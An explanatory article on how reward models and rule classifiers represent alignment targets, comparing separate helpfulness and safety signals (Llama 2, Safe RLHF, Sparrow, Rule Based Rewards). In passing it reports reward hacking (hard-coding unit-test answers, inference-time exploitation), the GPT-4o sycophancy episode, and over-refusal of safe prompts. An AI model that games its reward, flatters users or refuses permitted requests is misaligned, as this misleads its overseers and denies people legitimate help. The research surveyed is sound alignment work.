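# Separate reward models and rule-specific classifiers for different alignment targets

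## How reward models and classifiers carry an alignment target

An alignment target is something developers want an AI system to achieve or respect. Chatbot developers have several at once, such as answering questions well, declining to help with serious harm, and following particular written rules, like giving no financial advice. Nobody knows how to write a program that determines whether a reply was helpful, so developers train models to judge. A reward model reads a response and returns a score. A classifier reads a text and returns a verdict, usually based on a probability. These scores and verdicts are signals that stand for a target. Researchers call the language model that they train or guard with these signals the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

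Some developers combine every target into one signal. Others build a separate signal for each target. Meta, for example, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety for its Llama 2 chat models. A separate signal can also be a score for one written rule or a classifier for one class of harm. Whether separate signals make a system safer depends a good deal on how a single signal is produced and what errors it has.

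### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models for chatbots come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

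*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early reward model, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers used roughly 13,000 prompts to fine-tune GPT-3 and some 33,000 to train the reward model. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairwise comparisons. Meta used a simpler protocol for Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *LLAMA 2*, 2023). An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses sampled from two variants of the model, picked the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons.

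A pile of choices is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If r(·) is the score, the probability that an annotator picks the chosen response over the rejected one is

σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

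The function σ turns any difference, however large, into a number between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the response that the annotator chose and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss (with the natural logarithm) is about 0.20. Now swap the scores, so that the rejected response has the 2.0. The difference becomes −1.5, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss climbs to 1.70. A tie costs 0.69. Pairs in the wrong order also pull harder on the model's weights: here the reversed pair pulls about four and a half times as hard as the correctly ordered one.

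The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. This kind of reward model therefore has no natural zero, and OpenAI's researchers had to set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A score of 2 from one reward model also need not mean the same as a 2 from another, which is a problem when adding scores from different models.

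The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that returns one number instead of predicting the next word. Touvron and colleagues started theirs from checkpoints of the chat model so that it would have the same knowledge as the model whose responses it scores. They worried that a mismatch in knowledge could lead the reward model to favour made-up facts.

Disagreement among people limits how well a reward model's score can represent what they want. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons. Meta's safety reward model matched annotators on 94.3% of the safety pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore fairly reliable for telling good responses from bad ones, but hardly distinguishes good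 responses from slightly better ones. The reward model's accuracy can also fall quickly as the policy improves and writes responses unlike those in the original comparisons, so Meta gathered new comparisons in weekly batches.

### Training the policy, and holding it back

In the last step the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to run, this can carry the policy far from the model it started as. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift:

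reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is usually called the KL penalty. The constant β sets its strength. Meta used 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models, which means that a response that training has made a thousand times more probable loses about 0.07 from its reward. The penalty is largest for responses that the starting model would almost never have written.

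Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026. Developers include it because they distrust the score. The penalty contains no information about the target, so it penalizes a change towards better answers as much as an equally large change towards worse ones.

Reward hacking means gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the reward signal without meeting the target. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess can close its cameras instead of cleaning the room. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats this decade-old example alongside a newer one, in which language models hard-code the answers to unit tests instead of writing working programs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the proxy reward that training maximises from the true objective,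 which nobody can observe directly. It describes hacking as occurring when optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and lower the true objective.

Errors in a learned reward model are seldom obvious. Annotators may tend to choose longer answers because longer answers often contain more information. The reward model can then learn to reward length itself, or a confident style, as *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) points out, and the policy learns to pad its answers. Early in training, the score and the real quality rise together, so it is easy to miss when they later diverge.

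Bai and colleagues showed the divergence in an experiment that Lambert reproduces. They split a set of preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This is a rather mild test, because both reward models were fitted to comparisons from the same pool. The second could expose errors peculiar to the first, but an error common to both would have raised both scores. Lambert considers this kind of over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF, since the reward is itself a learned model.

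### Thresholds and their mistakes

A classifier's task is cruder because its output must end in a yes or a no. The model itself typically returns a probability. In Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind, one component estimated the probability that a conversation had broken a given rule (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Someone has to choose a threshold to turn that probability into a verdict, and any threshold can lead the classifier to flag a conversation that followed the rule or miss one that broke it.

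A set of counts makes this concrete. XSTest is a collection of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports how often a language model refused each kind after fine-tuning that taught it a fixed refusal. The percentages convert to these numbers:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 152 | 48 | 200 |
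| Safe prompts | 23 | 227 | 250 |

The refusals here come from the policy itself, but a separate classifier's verdicts can be sorted into the same four categories. Recall, the share of unsafe prompts that the system refused, is 152 of 200, or 76%. Precision, the share of refusals that were justified, is 152 of 175, or 87%. The false refusal rate, the share of safe prompts that the system refused, is 23 of 250, or 9.2%.

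Precision depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Nearly half of the prompts in XSTest are unsafe, a much larger share than in ordinary traffic. If 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe and the two refusal rates stayed the same, the system would refuse 76 unsafe requests and about 911 safe ones, and precision would drop below 8%. Real users' safe requests mostly sound less alarming than XSTest's, so actual precision should be higher, but even a small false refusal rate can produce most of the refusals when unsafe requests are rare.

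Moving the threshold reduces either missed violations or false alarms but increases the other. Meta's safety reward model gave low scores to unsafe responses, and Touvron and colleagues set the filtering threshold at 0.15. On their test set, this gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. For every 100 unsafe responses, the filter caught 55 and missed 45, while flagging about 7 safe ones by mistake. A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe responses but also flagged more safe ones.

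Chatbots in 2023 had a noticeable problem with false refusals, such as refusing to tell a programmer how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. *XSTest* (2023), which introduced 250 safe prompts to test for this problem, found that a Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of them. Reward models can cause false refusals, but so can system prompts. A Mistral model fully refused 0.8% of the same prompts, and 9.6% when a system prompt told it to be careful.

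### Shaping the policy or checking its output

A developer can use a signal during training to shape the policy. They can also use it at deployment to select among the policy's outputs or block them, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

Sparrow used the same reward models in training and at deployment. During training, their scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty to limit drift. At deployment, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies to each message, four of them based on web search results, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, but only during training, while this reranking adds compute to every reply. Glaese and colleagues got their best results by combining the two methods. People preferred the replies more often, and Sparrow broke fewer rules when testers tried to make it break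 them.

A signal's errors matter in both training and deployment. Over thousands of training updates, the policy can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward model, and that behavior stays in its weights after the reward model is gone. At deployment, picking the highest-scoring of many samples can also exploit such flaws, even though the policy is no longer being updated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with proxy reward models trained on preferences from a known "true" reward. In some runs, choosing the sample with the highest proxy score from a larger set lowered the true reward, and the problem was worse when the training labels were noisy or few.

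A blocking filter can withhold every response, whereas selection always returns one, even when all eight candidates are bad. Lambert mentions two such filters, Llama Guard and WildGuard, which screen a chatbot's prompts and responses. A filter can stop a harmful response that training failed to prevent, and its operators can change the threshold in an afternoon without retraining the policy. Its mistakes affect users directly, because they either see harmful responses or have harmless requests refused.

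Each signal described so far represents one target, but in practice targets conflict. Glaese and colleagues observe that an agent that answers every question with "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful. OpenAI faced this conflict with InstructGPT, which used a single reward model for all its targets. During training, the researchers told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness, even for potentially harmful requests, but in the final evaluations they asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Under either instruction, the contractors resolved the conflict themselves, and the reward model received only the result.

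Adding reward signals can also cause problems. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, published within days, reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

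What does a developer gain by giving each target its own signal, and what happens to that gain when the signals must be combined into one decision?

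## Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is a well-documented early example of a chatbot trained with two reward models. Earlier research had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, and Touvron and colleagues expected that a single reward model would struggle to score both well. They gave the example of bomb-making instructions, which can be helpful to the person who asked for them and still break the safety guidelines. Meta therefore trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used a switching rule to turn the two scores into one reward.

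### What Meta separated and what it shared

The separation began with the annotators' instructions. For the helpfulness comparisons, annotators judged how well each response fulfilled the request. For the safety comparisons, they were told, among other things, to focus on adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out an unsafe response. They also recorded which responses were safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta excluded any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also find the safer response better. This kept some of the strongest conflicts between helpfulness and safety out of the safety data.

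The two reward models also had separate weights, and Meta trained the safety model on an additional objective, telling safe responses from unsafe ones. The added objective raised the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%, although overall accuracy rose by less than a point.

Both reward models started from pretrained checkpoints of the chat model, had the same architecture, and shared some training data. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety comparisons and of open-source preference data. The safety model learned from all of Meta's safety comparisons and a public harmlessness dataset by Anthropic, with helpfulness comparisons making up the last 10% of the mix. Touvron and colleagues found that this 10% was especially useful for choosing between two safe responses, where safety alone gives little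 reason to favour either. The overlap improved accuracy, but it also made the two models more likely to make the same mistakes.

### How much the two models differed

Meta tested both reward models on comparisons that it had held out from training, and counted how often each agreed with the annotators.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
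| Safety, one response significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one response significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Meta's safety reward model beat its helpfulness reward model by only 1.7 percentage points on the safety test, but the helpfulness model led by 7 points on the helpfulness test.

The gap on safety is small partly because 82% of the pairs in Meta's safety data have no safe-unsafe contrast, and these dominate the average. The safety model was right 94.3% of the time when one response was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9% of the time when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Where annotators saw a significant difference between responses, the safety model erred 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1%, so using the safety model cut errors nearly in half. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on these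 clear cases the most important for improving the chat model.

The training mixes probably account for some of the asymmetry. The safety model's data included only a small share of helpfulness comparisons, while the helpfulness model's data included a substantial amount of safety data. The helpfulness model was in effect a mixed model, and it did nearly as well on safety overall as the safety model. Meta's accuracy tables compare the two models with each other and with reward models from outside Meta. They include no Meta model trained equally for both targets, so they don't show how much the split improved accuracy.

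The benefit of separate scores is clearer in individual responses. An explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. A refusal to help someone cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. Averaging would give the two responses nearly equal scores, about 0.60 and 0.58, and hide which target each one fails. Touvron and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the tension between safety and helpfulness, so they are not typical.

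Developers can use the same two scores to track how a chat model changes with its training. Meta varied the amount of safety data in training and asked each resulting model for jokes to use at a comedy roast. With 1% of the safety data, the model wrote insults, which scored 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. With all of it, the model refused and suggested politer humour, which scored 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness. A developer who saw only a single rising score could have missed the drop in helpfulness.

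### Asking raters one question or two

Meta separated instructions, data and weights at the same time. Other researchers have tested parts of the split more directly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the questions that raters answer. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses independently for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Unlike in Meta's data, both rankings covered the same pairs, so a response could win one and lose the other. For example, a full answer to a question about committing a crime would rank above a refusal on helpfulness and below it on harmlessness.

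For comparison, the researchers had crowdworkers give a single overall preference between responses from the project's first round. Agreement among raters was 61.65% on this merged question, compared with 69.00% on the separate helpfulness question and 66.53% on the separate safety question. The researchers also inspected 10% of the labels and approved at least 90% of those from the separate questions, but fewer than 80% of those from the merged one.

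Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to confusion among crowdworkers, who don't know how to give a single verdict when the targets conflict. Another possible explanation is that raters may understand both targets but disagree about how much risk to accept for more helpfulness. Separate questions would raise agreement in that case too, because raters would no longer have to weigh the targets against each other. The developer would have to weigh them instead when combining the scores. That can be an improvement, since the developer's choice is at least explicit and consistent, but it doesn't resolve the raters' disagreement.

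A merged question can also work better when labelers are told what to prioritize. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, who were told to put helpfulness first, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Dai and colleagues because the prompts and responses were different, but it suggests that written priorities are an alternative to splitting the question. *Safe RLHF* doesn't test this alternative, since it compares only separate questions and a single overall preference.

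The researchers also trained a policy on the merged preferences. It became notably more helpful than the starting model, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the policy trained with separate labels. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels, because the separate-label policy was also trained with a different method, one that keeps harm below a limit.

### Whether one reward model can do both jobs

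Touvron and colleagues argue that training two models with separate weights makes reward modelling easier. Their reason is that a single model has to score a full answer above a refusal when a request is harmless and do the opposite when it is dangerous, so it must learn to recognise adversarial prompts as well as rank answers.

Separate reward models still require a way to recognise dangerous prompts. Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses so that its switching rule would use the safety score for them. Splitting the reward model therefore moved part of the task to the tags and the rule.

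Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested how much accuracy a single model loses by learning both targets. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which comes in separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. From each of six small language models, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness part, one on the harmlessness part and one on both. They repeated everything with three random seeds, which made 54 reward models. This table gives each kind's average accuracy on validation data of the kind it was trained on:

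| Starting model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

Mixing the data lowered accuracy in every row. Within SmolLM2, the drop shrank as the models grew, from about 6 points below the average of the two single-target models to 4 and then 1. We would expect this if the difficulty lies in recognising the kind of prompt, which a more capable model can learn to do. The GPT-2 family doesn't fit this pattern. Its largest model had the biggest drop, though that model's accuracy with mixed data also varied a lot between seeds.

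The researchers then ran the reward models on three public benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They counted chat and reasoning tasks as tests of helpfulness and safety tasks as tests of harmlessness. Two of the safety tasks use XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. The harmlessness-only models picked the right response for 98.7% of the prompts that call for a refusal, but for only 5.8% of the prompts that deserve an answer. The helpfulness-only models got 11.5% and 91.4%. Neither kind had learned to tell dangerous prompts from safe ones, since the first scored refusals higher almost regardless of the prompt and the second did the same with answers. The mixed models got 86.1% and 63.9%, and were the only ones to do better than chance on both.

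These figures complicate the researchers' main measure, behavioural retention. This is the share of test items the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one of the two single-target models got right. Average retention was 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on the harmlessness tasks. It was much higher on some simple tests, such as refusing offensive requests (0.87), and fell to about 0.24 on several tests that set a correct answer against an attractive wrong one.

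Retention is a demanding standard, because a model that always favours refusals and a model that always favours answers will together be right about nearly every XSTest prompt. A developer could benefit from that only by knowing in advance which of the two to trust for each prompt. If all three models guessed at random on two-way comparisons, the mixed model would still retain 0.5. An average of 0.567 therefore doesn't mean that joint training destroyed 43% of what the separate models had learned.

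Some of the losses were still serious. On a set of dangerous requests that call for refusal, the harmlessness-only models were right 95.8% of the time and the mixed models only 41.6%. The mixed models usually scored the compliant response above the refusal, so a policy trained against one would learn to comply with the requests it most needs to refuse.

The harmlessness-only models also beat the others on some of the trickier helpfulness tests. On one set of adversarial instructions, they were right 64.7% of the time, against 22.8% for the helpfulness-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to responses that are only superficially helpful. A simpler explanation may be that these models tend to prefer worse answers, which would help them on any test where the attractive answer is wrong. On AlpacaEval Easy, an ordinary instruction-following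 test, they preferred the worse answer about 82% of the time.

### What happens inside a mixed reward model

To find out why the targets interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova examined individual neurons, a network's computing units. They ranked the neurons in each reward model by average activation on the relevant data and treated the top 10% as important for that target. They then set those neurons' activations to zero (ablation). In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy fell by 12 points on harmlessness tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, it fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Neurons that improve accuracy on one target therefore often reduce it on the other.

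The two sets of important neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered performance by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, whereas ablating the neurons that were important for only one target lowered it by at most 1.2 points on either type of task.

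To test whether shared neurons just hold knowledge that both targets need, such as grammar or the topic of a prompt, the researchers copied the activations of these neurons from each single-target model into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both sets of activations changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. This supports the researchers' view that the targets compete for the same neurons, at least on the harmlessness tasks, though there were only eight of them. The average on helpfulness tasks was −0.039, which is too close to zero to conclude much from.

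Two separate models avoid this competition because each has its own neurons. It is less certain that the competition occurs in large reward models. The largest model in the experiment had 1.7 billion parameters, all the training data came from one dataset, and the researchers leave larger models and other model families to future work. They also did not train a policy with the reward models.

Larger reward models with a single score now do well on tests of both helpfulness and safety. *R3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version of RM-R1, a family of reward models, scored 95.3% on RewardBench's chat comparisons, 83.1% on the hard chat comparisons and 91.9% on safety. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 94.1%, 74.6% and 85.2%. These results are strong evidence that one reward model can learn both to rank answers and to recognise dangerous prompts. However, the comparison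 has no matching pair of single-target models, so combining the targets may still lower accuracy.

### Splitting the reward during training

A reward model's high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a policy trained with it will behave well. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared split and single rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about a request before answering it. For prompts labeled harmful, the reward came from a moderation tool that scores responses in categories such as hate and violence. A response got the full reward of 1 if its highest category score was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. For prompts labeled harmless, the reward came from GRM, an open-source reward model for general preferences.

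Training at first used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests, because the safety reward alone provided little incentive to do anything else.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was the split design, which mixed in harmless prompts scored by their own helpfulness reward. The other was to use GRM, the general preference reward, on the harmful prompts as well. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% and plotted how often each trained model withstood attacks against how often it answered safe XSTest prompts. The two remedies' curves lay close together. Combining the remedies, with GRM throughout and an even mix of prompts, gave a shifted but equivalent curve.

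Kim and colleagues chose the split rewards because they covered a wider range of tradeoffs between safety and refusals, so a developer could get a safer model by accepting more refusals. At a given level of safety, however, splitting the rewards did not clearly reduce refusals. Even the wider range may not come from the split, because one design took its safety signal from a moderation tool and the other from a general preference model. These would probably push a policy in different directions even if each were the only reward.

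*Pragma-VL* (2026) reports a much larger difference for a model that handles images as well as text. The researchers built three reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and changed only the scoring head, the last part of the network, which turns its internal state into a score. With a single head, the trained policy gave the same stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests, and its results fell far below the original model's. Heads arranged in sequence brought marginal improvements, and heads in parallel worked best. Because all the designs shared one underlying network, this is evidence for separate scores but not for fully separate models. The single-head collapse may be specific to this set-up, since Kim and colleagues saw no similar collapse with their single preference reward.

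### Recent practice

Published training methods from 2025 still often separate helpfulness from safety, and some separate them further than Meta did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reward models for the reasoning model R1, each trained on a different kind of data. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, with preferences that DeepSeek generated by prompting its earlier model V3. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and was trained to judge each response on its own. It is therefore closer to a classifier, and its score has a natural boundary between safe and unsafe that the helpfulness score lacks.

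The two models can also differ in size. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the helpfulness model starts from Llama 3 70B and the safety model from Llama 3 8B. The helpfulness data covers general conversation, instruction following and reasoning. The safety data, labelled by expert annotators, covers only adversarial prompts and responses with harmful intent.

*AlphaAlign* (2025) uses no learned safety model. It pairs a helpfulness reward with a program that checks whether the final answer matches known refusal phrases. The policy gains reward for refusing malicious prompts and loses it for refusing harmless ones. The check takes little compute and leaves no learned safety reward model to exploit, but it detects refusals rather than harm. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead scores the content of the response separately for safety and helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals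 to Safe-Completions* (2025) counts a safe alternative or redirection as a form of help, so a response can earn a high reward on a risky prompt without refusing or fully complying. All four methods still use a single safety signal for every kind of harm.

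## Scoring each rule separately

A safety score can drop because a response insults someone or because it recommends a dose of medicine, and a developer can't tell which from the score alone. Developers can instead write down the rules a chatbot should follow and score responses against each one. Glaese and colleagues did this for Sparrow in 2022, and researchers at OpenAI later adapted the idea so that a language model could do most of the judging.

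### Sparrow's rules and the people who tried to break them

Sparrow had 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand without reading the rest. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Others barred Sparrow from claiming to have a body or feelings, endorsing conspiracy theories or repeating itself unnecessarily. The researchers, who were not aiming for a complete list, drew on published work about harmful language for the harm rules and consulted a legal expert on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice. They based the helpfulness rules mostly on failures they saw in an early version.

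To collect data, the researchers showed a rater one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, a method called adversarial probing. The rater then marked the conversation on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded the "unsure" answers and merged the others into two groups, which left a yes/no judgement about one rule in one conversation. They collected 14,576 conversations this way and used 70% for training and the rest for testing.

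Some rules had far more ratings than others. The rule against claiming feelings or opinions had 4,302, while the rule against sexually aggressive statements had 284. The researchers had capped how much harmful material they collected to protect the raters.

### One reward model for all the rules

Sparrow had a single rule reward model for all 23 rules. Its input was the conversation followed by a question that quoted a rule and asked whether Sparrow had followed it. The score came from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". To check a different rule, the researchers only had to change the quoted text.

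This design lets the model apply what it learns about one rule to related rules, for example from insults to harassment. It also saves computation, because the conversation comes before the rule in the input and the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for every rule. Glaese and colleagues still expected that handling hundreds or thousands of rules would require a different architecture.

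The rule reward model, the preference reward models and the policy all started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. The researchers froze the lower 64 layers and trained only the top 16, so that all the models could share one copy of the frozen layers and fit in memory. If the frozen layers represent some distinction poorly, such as the difference between a joke and a threat, the policy and the reward models that score it all have the same weakness.

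### What the rule scores changed

When raters tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the four helpfulness rules and a catch-all rule against harmful statements.

Training Sparrow on the preference reward alone made people like its responses much more, but also made it break rules more often. Adding the rule reward lowered the violation rate, as did including conversations designed to provoke violations among the training prompts. Doing both gave the lowest rate. The rule scores therefore carried information that the preference score lacked, although part of the improvement came from the choice of training prompts.

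Sparrow's compliance did not improve for five rules: those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sparrow could search the web, and often found convincing pages that supported medical advice or even a stereotype. The researchers had also collected less data on these rules. Many of the people who compared responses for the preference data had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked rule-breaking answers without noticing.

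A lack of data can't be the whole explanation. The rules against medical and legal advice had 1,168 and 1,022 ratings. The rules on conspiracy theories (734), threats (517) and sexual aggression (284) had fewer, yet none of these three is among the five. Threats may be easier to recognise than microaggressions.

### Specific rules against one general rule

Glaese and colleagues tested whether it is worth having many rules when a developer could just ask whether a response is harmful. They collected 1,078 conversations with a prompted version of Chinchilla. In about half, raters tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break the general rule against harmful statements, with the specific harm rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against all the rules, with two raters for each rule and no rater judging more than five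 rules per conversation.

Raters were more likely to get the model to break a rule when they were instructed to target that rule. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which people seldom thought of as a harm to look for.

Raters also agreed more about specific rules than about the general one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general harm rule.

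The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same conversations to predict whether any rule had been broken. One scored each conversation against the text of each rule and used the highest violation probability. The other made a single prediction without any rule text as input. The researchers compared the two by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violating conversation above a randomly chosen compliant one.

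| Training data | Classifier that reads the rules | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-reading classifier did better with half the data than the general classifier with all of it. That matters when collecting data means exposing people to abuse. However, the test set had only about 160 conversations, and the classifiers differed in design. The rule-reading one answered "yes" or "no" in words, as language models do, while the general one used a newly added output layer. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from the rules.

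### Rule Based Rewards

Redirecting human raters takes time when the rules change. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters favoured replies that gave users considering self-harm a US hotline number, which would not have helped people outside the US. Correcting a habit like this often requires collecting new labels. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) replaced most of the human safety labels with a language model's verdicts, which they added directly to the reward.

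The method starts with a written policy that assigns a type of response to each kind of request. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses an intent to self-harm should get a soft refusal that acknowledges their feelings. A request to classify hateful text should get a full answer.

The researchers then break the ideal response down into propositions, simple statements that are true or false of a response. For example, a proposition might be that the response contains a short apology, that it uses judgmental language, or that it provides at least part of what the user asked for. A language model grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Combinations of propositions determine which of five classes the response falls into, from ideal to containing disallowed content. The researchers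 labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts. The largest grader was right about 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.8% for the next largest.

The total reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus an ordinary reward model's score:

total(x, y) = h(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_N φ_N(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each φ is the probability that the grader assigned to a proposition or class, and each w is its weight. Hard refusals have 20 such terms.

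To fit the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt whose order of quality they already knew, typically an ideal one, two flawed ones and one with disallowed content. For every pair, the fitting procedure minimises

max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better)),

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

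Suppose a user asks for a malicious program, and the policy produces three candidate responses. One apologises briefly and declines, one declines at tedious length, and one supplies the program. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the class weights by hand, and their values make the arithmetic easy: 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for an acceptable one with imperfect style, and −1 for one with disallowed content. If the grader is certain of each class, and with invented helpfulness scores, the totals are:

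| Response | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total | Total with weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 10.50 |
| Long-winded refusal | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 4.13 |
| Working program | 3.0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −7.00 |

The grader judged all three correctly, yet with the original weights the malicious program still earns the highest reward. Multiplying those weights by ten corrects the order. Fitting is meant to produce weights that are just large enough, and here multiplying the original weights by 2.4 would give every better response a reward at least 1 higher than any worse one. In the real experiment with a medium-sized policy, multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the share of hard refusals in the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5%. The fitted weights raised it to 76.7%.

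The researchers compared three large models, each trained with a different reward. Team members judged the responses without knowing which model produced them.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

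F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats safety and the avoidance of false refusals as equally important. The rule-based model scored higher than the human-feedback model because it refused far fewer harmless requests, but it was also less safe. A developer who considers one unsafe response worse than several false refusals could reasonably prefer human feedback.

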